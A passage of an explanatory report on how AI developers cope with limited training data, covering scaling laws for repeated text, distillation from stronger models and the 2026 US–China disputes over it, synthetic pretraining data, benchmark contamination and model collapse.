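| One model, one pass over 100 million tokens | 0.1 billion | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| One model, one pass over 1 billion tokens | 1 billion | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Eight models, 32 passes each over 100 million tokens | 25.6 billion | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |

By this estimate, training on one tenth of the text took about 26 times as much compute. The estimate doesn't count repeated layers, though, and for half of the training each model ran ten of its 30 layers five times. Including those repeats raises the figure to around 43 times.

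Mandal and colleagues, most of whom work at Q Labs, then looked for a method that needed less computation. They saved a copy of the model every two passes during one or two long runs, instead of training every member of the ensemble from scratch. Each copy also learned from the one before it, and they used a small set of held-out text to set each copy's weight in the average. This method matched the eight-model ensemble after about 56 passes in total instead of 256. After 256 passes it was equivalent to having 12 times as much text, and another 704 passes raised this only to 12.9 times.

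Ensembles also need a fair amount of compute before they help. With a budget of four passes, one model that made all four had a loss of 3.37, while an ensemble of four models that made one pass each had a loss of 3.69. On three small tests, average accuracy rose from 64.4% for the eight-model ensemble to 66.0% after 960 passes, with a standard error of about one point on each test.

### Scaling laws for repeated text

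An entrant would like to know in advance how many passes to make and how large a model to train. The Chinchilla law can't help much, because it assumes that every token is new. Muennighoff and colleagues adapted it by replacing the number of tokens with an effective number:

effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of different tokens in the corpus, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If R* is 7.75, repeated passes are never worth more than a single pass over a corpus 8.75 times as large. The formula implies that extra passes never do harm, but in the experiments they did.

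Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, corrected this by adding a penalty for overfitting. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion tokens, for up to 16 passes. Their simplest formula is

loss = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (U × (1 + R))^(−β) + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are the Chinchilla law, which treats repeated tokens as new. The last term is the penalty, which grows with every extra pass and with the number of parameters per token of text, N/U. The constant P measures how easily a given way of training overfits. The table applies their fitted constants to a model with 250 million parameters and a corpus of 200 million tokens.

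| Passes | Data term | Penalty | Loss, usual weight decay | Loss, ten times the weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.03 | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 3.36 | 3.35 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 3.27 | 3.22 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 3.36 | 3.18 |

With the usual weight decay, the model does best at about eight passes and then gets worse. Strong weight decay cuts P by about 70%, so the model is still improving at 16 passes. But strong weight decay raises the loss when text is plentiful. For one pass over 6 billion tokens, the formula gives the same model a loss of 2.82 with the usual weight decay and 2.97 with the strong setting.

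On runs with more than one pass over the data, the simple formula explained 95% of the variation in loss, and the older one explained 58%. A version with four constants, in which each further pass does more damage than the one before, explained 99%.

The penalty also changes how a developer should spend a fixed amount of compute. If C is the number of operations, then C = 6 × N × U × (1 + R), and rearranging gives

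N × R = C/(6U) − N

The left side is the part of the penalty that the developer controls. At fixed compute, a larger model gets fewer passes over the corpus, which lowers the product. The larger model also lowers the Chinchilla term for model size. But the developer then processes fewer tokens in total, which raises the data term, so the best model size balances these effects.

Lovelace and colleagues tested the advice by training the model each formula recommended. These are the results for 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Perplexity expresses the model's uncertainty as roughly the number of equally likely next tokens, so lower is better.

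| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Muennighoff and colleagues had advised smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the older formula, which came from another laboratory's runs. When they refitted the constants to Muennighoff's data, the older formula also favoured larger models.

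*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) also includes a separate term for overfitting and accounts for the price of data. When data are free, the best plan is the same as under the Chinchilla law. As data get more expensive, the best plan shifts towards a smaller corpus and more passes over it. This doesn't conflict with the advice to enlarge the model, because Lovelace and colleagues assume a fixed corpus, while Bryant lets the developer choose how much data to buy.

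### What the exchange is worth to an entrant

These experiments are tiny by commercial standards. Even Kim and colleagues' largest corpus is a ten-thousandth the size of the text used to train Llama 3.1. Q Labs calls the behaviour of its methods at larger scale an open question, and Lovelace and colleagues cannot confirm that their formula holds for commercial models.

Suppose, though, that the Slowrun's ratio of extra computation to saved data held, and that an entrant with 1.5 trillion tokens wanted to match a rival's 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion. The rival's run took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The entrant would need 26 times as many, or 1.6 × 10²⁶, which is roughly three times Epoch AI's estimate for Llama 4 Behemoth, a model that only a company of Meta's size could attempt. Mandal and colleagues' method would reduce the multiple to about 5.6 and the total to around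 3.5 × 10²⁵, before counting repeated layers. Few startups could afford either run, and they can download 15 trillion tokens of web text for free.

Using more computation to make up for limited data looks much better for a small, specialised corpus, such as a publisher's archive of engineering manuals. Compute for 100 million tokens costs thousands of dollars at most, and there may be no public substitute for the text. An entrant can also mix its scarce text with free web text. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models at Apple on such mixtures, for example 50 million tokens of German with unlimited English. Repeating the scarce text up to 15 or 20 times gave the best results, because the steady supply of new English text limited overfitting. Larger models overfitted faster, but reached a lower loss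 before overfitting.

Before repeating a corpus many times, an entrant should check whether it has defined useful text too narrowly. Sedova and colleagues compared the best 1% of a web corpus (26 million tokens) with the rest of the top 10%. After 30 billion tokens of training, the model trained on the top 1% had a loss of 2.80, and the model trained on the broader selection had a loss of 2.33.

More compute cannot recover a fact that is missing from the corpus. If the engineering archive never mentions a particular pump, a model cannot learn the pump's operating pressure from another hundred passes over the archive. The multiples above come from average loss on held-out text of the same kind, which mostly reflects common patterns of language. They probably overstate how much compute helps with rare cases, where a rival with ten times the text has more examples to train on.

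### Why better methods may also help the leader

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, argue that methods which need less data weaken firms whose strength is data only partly, because they have two effects. The access effect lets more firms reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets every firm, including the incumbent, get more out of the data it already has.

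The invoice companies from the first section show both effects. Suppose a new method makes every invoice worth five.

| | Startup, 10,000 invoices | Incumbent, 1 million invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Error before | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Error after | 7.5% | 5.6% |

The gap shrinks from 3 points to a little under 2, and the startup can now sell to customers who accept an error of 8%. But the method also takes the incumbent's error below 5.7%, and the startup would need about 660,000 invoices to reach 5.7% even with the new method. If a large group of customers had been waiting for an error that low, the incumbent would get all of them.

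Tucker and colleagues expect such thresholds to matter for products like self-driving cars. In a market where the best product takes nearly all the sales, a method that every firm adopts doesn't change their ranking. A large firm also gains more from the same improvement. If better recommendations raise time spent on a service by 5%, a company with a billion users earns far more from that than one with ten thousand.

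An incumbent whose system is already close to perfect may still gain at least as much from further improvement as a less accurate rival. A system that gets 99% of tasks right completes an average of 99 tasks before its first mistake, and one that gets 99.9% right completes 999. That 0.9-point gain may be worth more to a customer than the 10 points that took a rival from 80% to 90%.

Their argument is simplified in two ways. They assume that all firms have the same algorithms, which is true of the Slowrun, where the code is public, but probably not of the leading laboratories. They also leave out the cost of compute, although the methods that Kim and colleagues and Q Labs tested use a lot of it. An incumbent usually has more compute than an entrant, but while it still has good unused text, training on that text will improve its models more cheaply than repeating old text. It will gain more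 from these methods as its supply of new text runs out.

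## Learning from the outputs of a stronger model

Extra computation cannot give a model a fact that its training text lacks, but another developer's stronger model may have learned that fact and can answer a question about it for a cent or two. A small developer can collect such answers and train a model on them. This is called distillation, and the stronger model is called the teacher and the model being trained the student. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers changed their minds about how much ability a student can gain this way. In 2026 the practice became a subject of dispute between the American and Chinese governments.

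### How a student learns from a teacher

Suppose a startup wants a model that answers bookkeeping questions. It collects perhaps five thousand questions from textbooks and its own staff, sends each one to the teacher model, and records the reply. One question might ask how much of a £1,200 insurance premium, paid on 1 November for the next twelve months, counts as an expense in the year to 31 December. The reply would be that the cover costs £100 a month, that two of the months fall within the year, and that the expense is therefore £200.

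Next the startup throws out the bad replies, which is easy when the textbook gives the solution and much harder for open-ended advice. Finally it fine-tunes the student on the rest. The student predicts the teacher's reply one token at a time, and each training step adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's tokens slightly more probable.

A student model can learn more from the working than from the answer alone. If it sees only "£200", it can fit that example in many ways, including by memorising it, whereas the arithmetic shows a method that also works for rent or a software subscription.

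In Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's original version of distillation, the student model learned from the probabilities the teacher model gave to every possible answer. If the teacher labels a picture of a wolf as 70% "wolf", 25% "dog" and almost 0% "lorry", the student also learns that wolves look like dogs. Customers of a commercial chatbot usually get only the text, so each example carries less information.

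Even so, a few thousand examples can be enough if the student is already pretrained. The trillions of tokens of web text it was trained on covered double-entry bookkeeping many times, and fine-tuning mostly teaches it when and how to use that knowledge. Because of pretraining, the student's learning curve on the new task starts at a lower error. A model with random parameters would learn almost nothing from the same five thousand replies.

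### From Alpaca to s1

In March 2023 Rohan Taori, Ishaan Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford released Alpaca. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce 52,000 more for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, the smallest of Meta's first language models, on these cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five students on the team preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

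If a $600 model could match OpenAI's, holding data would not protect any firm from competitors. Two months later, Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested whether imitation could produce such a match in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT, but on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the models had closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks that the training examples covered heavily. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters had often missed their factual mistakes. More examples barely helped, while a bigger pretrained model helped a lot, so Gudibande and colleagues advised open developers to work on better base models.

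In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1. The same month, Niklas Muennighoff, Zitong Yang and colleagues showed in *s1* how few examples this kind of training might need. They collected 59,000 questions, dropped those that two Qwen models could already solve, and chose 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring questions that needed long reasoning. One of Google's Gemini models generated the reasoning for these questions. Fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

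The table gives scores on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition with 30 questions. The two teams tested separately, so small differences between their rows mean little.

| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Starting point for s1 | 26.7% |
| s1-32B | 1,000 examples from Gemini | 50.0% |
| s1-32B, made to reason for longer | The same | 56.7% |
| Qwen-32B trained by DeepSeek without a teacher | Trial and error on problems with known answers | 47.0% |
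| Qwen-32B distilled by DeepSeek | 800,000 examples from R1 | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | The teacher | 79.8% |

Muennighoff and colleagues also trained on all 59,000 examples, which took more than 50 times as much processor time and scored 53.3%, one more correct answer out of 30 than with the 1,000 chosen examples. Training on a random 1,000 scored only 36.7%. Choosing the examples well apparently helped about as much as having 59 times as many, though a test of 30 questions is too small to be sure. Gemini's final answer was right in only a little over half of the chosen examples, so the student model must have learned mostly how to work through a problem.

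The student models, the teacher models and the tasks had all changed since 2023. Meta had pretrained LLaMA 13B on 1 trillion tokens, and Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion, so the newer students started from far more training data. The teachers' outputs now included their reasoning. The 2025 teams also focused on mathematics and similar subjects, where a developer can often check the answers and a fluent style doesn't raise the score. Gudibande and colleagues had already found that imitation works for a narrow task with plenty of examples, so the later results qualify their conclusion more than they overturn it.

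DeepSeek's results support the earlier advice about the importance of base models. Its smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the same R1-generated examples as the larger students but scored 28.9% on the AIME 2024 math exam. A developer who trains a weak base model on R1's answers therefore still gets a weak model.

### The accusations of 2026

By early 2026 distillation was an ordinary part of building a model, and Ai2 had used it for Olmo 3. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, calls the method widely used and legitimate, and notes that leading laboratories distil their own models into cheaper versions. But it also accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms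 forbid this use.

DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and MiniMax for over 13 million. According to Anthropic, the three companies concentrated on coding, software tool use and multi-step reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

Later counts were larger. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July.

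If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges come to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining corpus such as FineWeb.

| Laboratory and period | Exchanges, at least | Tokens at 2,000 each | Share of 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, to February | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.002% |
| Moonshot, to February | 3.4 million | 7 billion | 0.05% |
| MiniMax, to February | 13 million | 26 billion | 0.2% |
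| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 302 billion | 2% |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 46 billion | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 24 billion | 0.2% |
| Zhipu AI, 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 7 billion | 0.05% |

These amounts are tiny for pretraining, and a developer could use free web pages instead. For fine-tuning, though, 16 million is 20 times the number of examples that DeepSeek used for its distilled models. At $25 per million tokens, the price Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.8 output in July 2026, all 32 billion tokens would cost only $800,000, about what Google pays Reddit in five days.

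The assumed average could easily be wrong by a factor of several, because coding sessions often run much longer than 2,000 tokens. Also, not every exchange becomes a training example. Anthropic says some laboratories used Claude to grade their own models' answers, and some requests may have been ordinary work. Outsiders cannot check the attributions, which depend on Anthropic's own account records.

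None of the three laboratories had answered the February accusation when TechInformed covered it. DeepSeek had responded to a similar suspicion the year before, telling the reviewers of its R1 paper in *Nature* that the model had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It added that its base model had been trained on web pages, some of which may contain text generated by OpenAI's models.

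American officials have gone further than the companies. In September, three agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, named six Chinese firms that they said had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the agencies consider distillation a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI.

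### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July 2026. It came third on the Intelligence Index from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Claude Opus 4.8. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, collected the prices and speeds of K3 and its competitors. The last column shows the cost of running the whole index, which accounts for some models using many more tokens than others to reach an answer.

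| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second | Cost of running the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | 73 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | 58 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | 69 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | 33 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | $4.40 | 177 | $712 |

K3 was therefore slow but nearly the best in quality, and it sold at a moderate discount. It beat Opus 4.8 on some tests, but a few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took the top of the index. Moonshot also had to stop taking new subscribers within days because it had too few servers. Over the three days around K3's release, shares fell 35% at Zhipu AI, 17% at MiniMax and 6.5% at Alphabet. Other news moved markets that week, but Taboga reads the pattern as a sign that K3 threatened other followers more than it threatened the leaders.

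A week after the release, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reports that the government threatened sanctions.

US officials have accused Moonshot of "IP theft" over its Kimi K3 model (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). In the article, Moonshot employee Randy Xian jokes in reply that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, the time between the public releases of Fable and K3. Other specialists object that the officials offered no evidence.

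Xian's point shows that Fable can't have shaped K3's pretraining, which takes far longer than two weeks for a model of that size. It doesn't rule out fine-tuning, which comes last and can be quick. But Anthropic's own September account gives the White House claim little support. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, but says the laboratories' campaigns were aimed at its Opus models. Fable appears in only one distillation case, in which Anthropic says Zhipu tried to use it and gave up.

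Taboga notes that Moonshot's alleged requests before February concerned the same abilities on which K3 later did best, although any laboratory would work hardest on the skills that customers pay most for. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* mentions that users had noticed an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, sometimes calling itself Claude. That is also weak evidence, because the web now contains many conversations with Claude. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it used such data to train K3.

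In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the charge against the company and also says that distillation is common practice in both countries. The two positions are slightly at odds.

### What a student cannot copy

Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of their progress comes from distillation. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, written in August when Zhipu announced that model, argues that distillation is not the main explanation. GLM-5.3 beat K3 on many tests with about 750 billion parameters, roughly a quarter as many as K3 has. But Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected.

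Events since then suggest that Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, does depend on its teacher models to some degree. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. This comes from one anonymous source, and GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, compared with 750 billion in Zhipu's existing model, so other things may have delayed it. An American rule of 19 November that limits Chinese firms' use of advanced chips abroad could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Zhipu has released GLM-5.4, which is built on the existing model.

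Safeguards work partly by hiding the model's reasoning. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, so a customer gets the answer and an outline of how the model reached it. In the bookkeeping example, the student model would see "£200, because only part of the year counts" and would have to work out the arithmetic on its own. Ordinary customers lose little by this, so the incumbent can protect its model with little harm to its business. But summarising doesn't hide the finished product, which for some tasks, such as writing a program, contains most of the method.

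A student can also go wrong in situations its teacher never got into. Suppose it copies the teacher well but departs from what the teacher would have done with probability ε at each step. Over T steps, the chance of at least one departure is

1 − (1 − ε)^T

If ε, the chance of a departure at each step, is 0.5%, the chance of at least one departure is about 5% for a task of ten steps and 63% for one of two hundred. Taboga argues that after a departure the student has no examples to guide it, because the teacher never made that mistake and so never showed how to recover. A model that learned by trial and error on its own attempts has practised recovering. The formula assumes that steps are independent and that every departure is serious, though many are harmless. Some teachers' written reasoning also includes false starts and corrections, from which a student can learn something about recovery.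 Still, the argument gives a reason to expect distilled models to do better on short tests than on long jobs.

DeepSeek's best distilled models came close to R1, their teacher, on mathematics but still scored below it. A developer can do better than pure copying by keeping only the teacher's correct answers, combining several teachers, or training the student further by trial and error. In the table of AIME scores, trial and error alone took a Qwen model to 47%, which suggests how hard it is to begin without a teacher. But a developer can start with the distilled model, at 72.6%, and continue training it by trial and error. Doing so requires compute and problems with checkable answers, and by that stage the entrant is paying for much the same work as the incumbent.

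In April, Kratsios expected the abilities of distilled models to prove fragile as leading developers got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This seems plausible for a laboratory that must return to the teacher model for every new version, but less so for one that has used a teacher to save time and can then train on its own.

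### Contracts, sanctions and the case for copying

Most leading American developers forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build a competing product. Stanford limited Alpaca to non-commercial research partly because OpenAI's terms contained such a clause. These terms bind only the people who accept them, though a company that finds a breach can close the account or sue. As of February, Anthropic had announced no lawsuits against the three laboratories (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). Copyright offers little help, since the specialists Shen quotes say a model's output has no copyright.

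For this reason some American lawyers want the government to act. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes three stages. First, the Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its Entity List, which would cut them off from American technology unless they got a licence. A presidential order would then bar American cloud companies from selling them computing power for training and allow sanctions on the individuals responsible. Finally, the laboratories would face full sanctions if they continued the distillation.

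The first stage may achieve little, as the essay partly concedes, because listed firms can rent chips abroad. Zhipu was added to the list in January 2025 and has since released several strong models. The later stages could hurt foreign companies that have built Chinese models into their work, and China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. According to the essay, it is unclear whether courts would treat a model's outputs as trade secrets. A charge of unauthorised computer access is more promising, but prosecutors could rarely enforce it against people in China.

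Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has asked Congress to make it a crime to distil a model intentionally in breach of its terms of service. Such a law would also apply to American startups, and prosecutors would find it far easier to enforce against them than against foreign firms. The incumbents would in effect write part of the criminal law, because their terms determine what counts as a breach. In May both houses of Congress were working on legislation against distillation, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had set up a joint system to counter it, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026).

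The Fudan commentary describes distillation as a widely accepted technique and the American campaign as political. Many people outside China were also unsympathetic. Lichtenberg describes commentators who pointed out that Anthropic had itself been accused of overreaching when it collected data, including in a case about scraping Reddit. In their view, Anthropic had learned from other people's work without asking and now objected when others did the same.

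Defenders of the developers can answer that customers agree to a developer's terms, while a web crawler usually agrees to nothing. This is only partly convincing, because many websites have terms that forbid automated copying, and AI companies have copied from some of them anyway. The fraud in opening the accounts is easier to condemn, because it would be wrong even if it had yielded nothing useful, and condemning it does not require a rule against learning from a competitor's outputs.

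An entrant that wants to avoid the dispute can choose an open-weight teacher. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, and the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. The entrant would still need a strong base model, but it can download that as well. The White House supports this route and defends open-weight models while accusing Moonshot, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Before K3, however, the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese laboratory Zhipu. If safeguards and sanctions slow the Chinese laboratories, small American developers who learn lawfully from their models will fall further behind too.

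## Training on text written by other models

Besides answering questions for distillation, a strong model can write text for pretraining. Pretraining takes billions or trillions of tokens, so if this works, a new developer that lacks text could generate it. By 2025, the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 had all reported using such text or gaining from it, according to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study by the data-curation firm DatologyAI.

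### Writing new text and rewriting old text

In one of the two main recipes developers use, a model writes new material from a short prompt, usually in the style of a textbook. If the prompt asks for a passage on bread for catering students, the model might write: "Yeast feeds on sugars in the flour and gives off carbon dioxide. Gluten traps the gas, so the dough rises. In a cold kitchen the yeast works slowly." All of this comes from what the model learned in its own pretraining, so it has to know the subject already.

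In the other method, a model rephrases an existing web page. A baking forum might contain the post "my loaf was a BRICK, turns out kitchen was 15 degrees, gave it 3 hrs not 1 and wow". The model might turn this into "Dough rises slowly in a cool room. At 15°C, one baker's dough needed three hours instead of one." It could also produce a table, or a maths problem with a worked solution. Because the facts come from the page, a much smaller model can do this, and the output covers as many subjects as the pages do.

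### Microsoft's phi-1 and the doubts about its score

Microsoft Research popularised the textbook recipe with phi-1, a model that writes short Python programs. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that most code on the web is poor teaching material, because it depends on files the reader can't see or only sets options. They had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 samples for educational value and trained a filter on the ratings, which cut 35 billion tokens of web code to about 6 billion. GPT-3.5 then wrote just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. Models tend to repeat themselves when given the same request many times, so the team varied the topic and intended reader of each textbook and the function names in the exercises.

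Phi-1 has 1.3 billion parameters and was pretrained on 7 billion tokens of text in four days, using eight graphics processors. It solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens of training text, solved 33.6%, or about 41% with a better prompt.

Most of the gain came from the exercises. In a version with 350 million parameters, filtering the web code raised the score from 12% to 18%, adding the textbooks raised it to 20%, and fine-tuning on the exercises raised it to 45%. HumanEval problems look a lot like exercises, so GPT-3.5 might have written near-copies of the test. Gunasekar and colleagues found no real copies when they matched strings of words, but when they compared code structure, 71 of the 164 problems had a close match. They deleted the matching exercises and retrained the model.

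| HumanEval problems | Number | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained without the matches | StarCoder, better prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close match in the exercises | 71 | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| No close match | 93 | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All | 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

The retrained model scored the same overall, so plain copying can't explain the result. But the original phi-1's whole lead over StarCoder came from the 71 problems that resembled its exercises, and it solved two fewer than StarCoder on the other 93. The team also had colleagues write 50 unusual problems, which GPT-4 graded. phi-1 scored 52% on these and StarCoder 51%. Overall, phi-1 seems to have matched a model twelve times its size with less than a hundredth of the text, and beaten it only on problems similar to its training exercises.

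String matching is a weak check for test questions in training data. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained Llama 2 13B on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Its score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, and the usual overlap checks did not detect the overlap. They also found paraphrases of 12.8% of the coding test HumanEval in CodeAlpaca, a dataset generated with GPT-3.5. A model trained on a test can reproduce its questions in the data it generates, without anyone intending it. The problem also affects ordinary web data, as they found 8 to 18% of HumanEval in two large web corpora, one of them StarCoder's.

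*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that Microsoft's next model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 17.2% on HumanEval after training on filtered web data, 34.1% with generated text in place of the web data, and 41.4% with both.

### Generated text against the same amount of web text

Leaked test questions matter less if researchers measure how well a model predicts ordinary text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, using more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. At the larger token budgets, a model trained on one part rephrased text and two parts web text needed only a fifth to a tenth as many tokens to reach the same loss as one trained on web text alone. Rephrased text alone gave no advantage over web text, and generated textbooks alone did clearly worse.

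The best share of rephrased text was around 30%, though this figure is rough because the search tested no shares between 20% and 50%. The estimated saving in tokens is probably too high, since the comparison used unfiltered Common Crawl text and a developer could have got part of the benefit by filtering it.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, most of them at Hugging Face, trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each, normally half rephrased and half original. Models trained on the best filtered web corpus averaged 13.8 points out of 100 on 12 tests, a low score because the models were so small. Rephrasing pages as tables, each with a question and answer, raised the average to 17.2. Generated text helped at every share of the training data from 10% to 90%, and the gains were largest between 60% and 80%.

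The two teams probably disagree about the best share because they measured different things. Kang and colleagues measured loss on natural text, and the tidier rephrased text gets, the less it resembles natural text. Niklaus and colleagues used tests, many of which ask questions about a passage, and training on tables with questions helps a model answer them. The table format raised the score on one reading test by 18.7 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 9.3 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data that merely look like the test. But customers also ask chatbots questions, so some of that training is useful outside the tests.

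DatologyAI reports a saving of similar size. Its 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.7% on 14 tests after 180 billion tokens, compared with 56.6% for a model trained on RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus. It needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the RedPajama model. DatologyAI sells this kind of curation. It also started from better pages than RedPajama contains, so rephrasing accounts for only part of the difference.

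Another of its experiments is closer to the problem a new entrant faces. DatologyAI trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each, but most of them had only 10 billion tokens of real text available.

| Training text, 20 billion tokens in total | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion real tokens, used twice | 45.5% |
| 10 billion real tokens plus a model's continuations of them | 46.2% |
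| 20 billion different real tokens | 46.2% |
| 10 billion real tokens plus DatologyAI's rephrasings | 50.4% |

On these tests, rewriting the text a developer already had helped more than doubling the amount of real text. But the generator was pretrained on far more than 20 billion tokens, so its rewrites may have contained knowledge that the real text lacked.

The method also works on a tiny corpus. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) uses the same 200 million tokens of web text and 300-million-parameter model size as the Stanford work on unlimited compute. Loss on real web text kept falling as the researchers added generated text. It fell further when they joined all the rephrasings of a page into one long document instead of shuffling them.

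Nobody has published such comparisons for models near commercial size. The largest model compared has 8 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues found that generated text helped somewhat less as models grew.

### Model collapse

If models learn from text that earlier models wrote, errors may build up from one generation to the next. The rare cases go first. Suppose each generation trains on 1,000 documents, and a dialect word appears on average in one document in 1,000. The chance that a new set of 1,000 documents doesn't contain the word at all is

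(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 37%

When a word is missing from the generated text used to train the next model, that model can't learn it, and neither can any later model in the chain. A word that appears in one document in 100 is almost certain to be included in that text.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) gave the name model collapse to the loss of variety in models trained on other models' output. They fine-tuned a small language model, Meta's OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity on real text, where lower is better, was 34 for the first model and 20 to 28 points higher for later ones. Prompted with a passage about English church towers, an early generation wrote of a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. The damage was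 minor when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation's training data.

Developers rarely throw away their real data, and Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, built their reply on that. They trained series of small models on children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the earlier ones, loss rose from model to model. When the new stories joined the old ones, loss stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment is a little odd.)

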